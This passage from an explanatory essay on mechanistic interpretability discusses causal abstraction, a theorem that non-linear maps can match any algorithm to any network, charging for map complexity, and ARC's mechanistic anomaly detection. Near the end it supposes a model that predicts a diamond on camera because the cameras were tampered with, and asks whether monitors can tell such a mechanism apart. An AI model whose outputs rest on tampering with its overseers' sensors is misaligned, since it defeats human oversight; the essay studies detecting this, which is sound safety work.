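The two explanations have different intermediate steps, but an examiner who can't tell which one a network uses can still report a length of four. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler explanations still left more than one. That is a problem for anyone who wants to know the mechanism, but the shortest length is still a single number if everyone uses the same language and the same test. They also ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node. This question is harder, because if the network works in the longer way, the shortest length isn't the complexity of its mechanism.

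### Matching any algorithm to any network

The shortest length is meaningful only if the test excludes bad explanations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a popular test, *causal abstraction*, can accept almost any explanation. Under this test, an algorithm describes a network if we can reversibly map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on both have matching effects. Researchers usually also require the map to be linear, but the definition doesn't.

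Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
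5. The network gives the right output for every input.

The theorem covers interventions that use values taken from real inputs, which are the ones researchers normally use.

The emerald networks illustrate such a map. Network A stores g and t, which we can map to the pair (g XOR t, t). The map is reversible, because another XOR with t recovers g. To test it, we take a green late stone, for which r = 0 and t = 1, and replace r with 1, its value for a green early stone. Under network B's algorithm, the green output should become 1 XOR 1 = 0 and the grue output should become 1. In network A, the map turns the new pair (1, 1) back into g = 0 and t = 1, so the outputs are 0 for green and 1 for grue, as predicted. Every other replacement also gives the predicted outputs, so network A counts as an implementation of network B's algorithm.

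This also weakens the earlier test, which separated the networks by flipping t. Under the new map, flipping t while holding r fixed means changing both of network A's neurons, and only the green output changes, as in network B. The test worked because we assumed each neuron was a separate part.

The map and the language used to describe the inputs do not affect which inputs produce the same activations in a layer. The earlier network with hidden neurons for "green or late" and "green and late" breaks the second assumption because that layer does not preserve the colour of some stones, so no algorithm that stores g there can match the network under any map.

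Sutter and colleagues used small trainable networks as maps. One task was to complete sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi then gives it to somebody. The algorithm records whether the giver was introduced first or second, then names the other person. An eight-layer map matched this algorithm almost perfectly to a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters at every stage of training, even when the model's weights were still random. An untrained model can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and the map must have supplied the solution.

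The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. In a simpler task about whether pairs of items are equal, accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that begins by copying the first item. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their map. In the sentence task, maps also failed when tested on names that had not appeared in their training. Requiring a map to work on such new cases would exclude some of the worst explanations.

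### Charging for the map

If the map's bits aren't counted, the shortest explanation of any network that meets the assumptions is the shortest algorithm for its rule that fits its layers. What happens inside the network would then make no difference, and the rule-only view would hold by default. The natural reply is to include the map's bits in the explanation's total length.

In the emerald example, reading a stored bit directly from a neuron takes 1 literal, and computing it as the XOR of two neurons takes 4. Each algorithm copies one output and computes the other with an XOR, so each takes 5 literals.

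| Explanation | Algorithm | Map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's algorithm in network A | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| B's algorithm in network A | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A's algorithm in network B | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B's algorithm in network B | 5 | 2 | 7 |

When the penalty is included, each network's own algorithm is again its shortest explanation. Both totals are 7, so the networks have different mechanisms of equal complexity.

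The experiments on language models give some support for penalizing more complex maps. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, simpler maps became good enough, and one- and two-layer maps eventually matched the algorithm perfectly. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. So the size of the map needed seems to reflect how much of the task the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for this reason but say they can't justify the preference formally. Even linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model, which suggests the maps had learned part of the task themselves.

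A map's complexity also depends on the language used to describe it. The XOR map needs 4 literals here because we took the neurons as basic and allowed only AND, OR and NOT. Someone who took the XOR of the two neurons as basic would get the opposite table. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, and point out that the similar debate about how powerful a probe should be was never resolved.

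The network's structure gives a reason to count linear maps as simple, whatever the examiner's preferences. The next layer can compute any linear combination of neurons in one step, but it needs more steps to compute an XOR. The absolute view could use this to assign bits according to the network's wiring, but the wiring does not determine how many bits an extra step should add. The relative view therefore seems closer to the truth about the bit counts, although the network itself limits which explanations are reasonable.

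### Telling mechanisms apart in practice

A real examiner has limited time, so it also matters whether anyone can detect a difference in mechanism efficiently. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), raises this question because of a problem in AI safety. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The model might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* sets out a three-step plan, and one of the steps is to check whether a particular output has the usual explanation.

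In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the hardest example comes from number theory. To test whether a number n is prime, the Fermat test picks a random a below n and checks whether

aⁿ ≡ a (mod n),

meaning that aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for some choice of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because its prime factors are all different and 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than each factor. So 561 and the prime 563 both pass, for different reasons.

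A stronger test separates them. Modulo a prime, only 1 and −1 square to 1. But 67² = 4,489, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, so 561 can't be prime. The Rabin-Miller test looks for such numbers among the powers of a and finds one quickly for most choices of a. However, people used the Fermat test for many years before they had a reliable fast test. ARC worries that training could produce a network that relies on something like the Fermat test when nobody has a way to find the stronger one.

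Christiano knows of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms lead to the same output and nobody has an efficient way to tell them apart. But he gives only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. It would be very surprising if such a claim held for every possible circuit, and the lack of a counterexample is weak evidence because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely.

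"Mechanism" also has a broader meaning here than in the rest of this discussion. A network that runs the Fermat test carries out the same steps for 561 as for 563, but the mathematical reason those steps lead to a pass is different. A probe or a circuit diagram could describe the computation completely without showing which reason applies.

A negative answer would therefore be a problem for interpretability as well as for testing. If no efficient method can recognise tampering, studying the model's internals won't provide one. ARC's alternatives rely on other facts. One alternative, for example, is to make the cameras so hard to tamper with that doing the intended task is easier than tampering.

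A negative answer would matter when measuring a concept's complexity by the length of an explanation. Suppose an examiner explains a network's concept as "prime" when the network actually accepts every number that passes the Fermat test for all a. Up to one million, the explanation is wrong about only 43 numbers, and listing them takes about 680 bits. To add those bits to the total, the examiner has to know which numbers they are. For numbers with hundreds of digits, factoring is too slow, so without a stronger test the examiner could neither list the errors nor count them. A negative answer would not affect measures of the whole network, such as the size of its compressed weights, because they don't require sorting cases by reason. Nor would it make the concept's complexity indeterminate, since an examiner with unlimited time could factor every number and see which reason applied.
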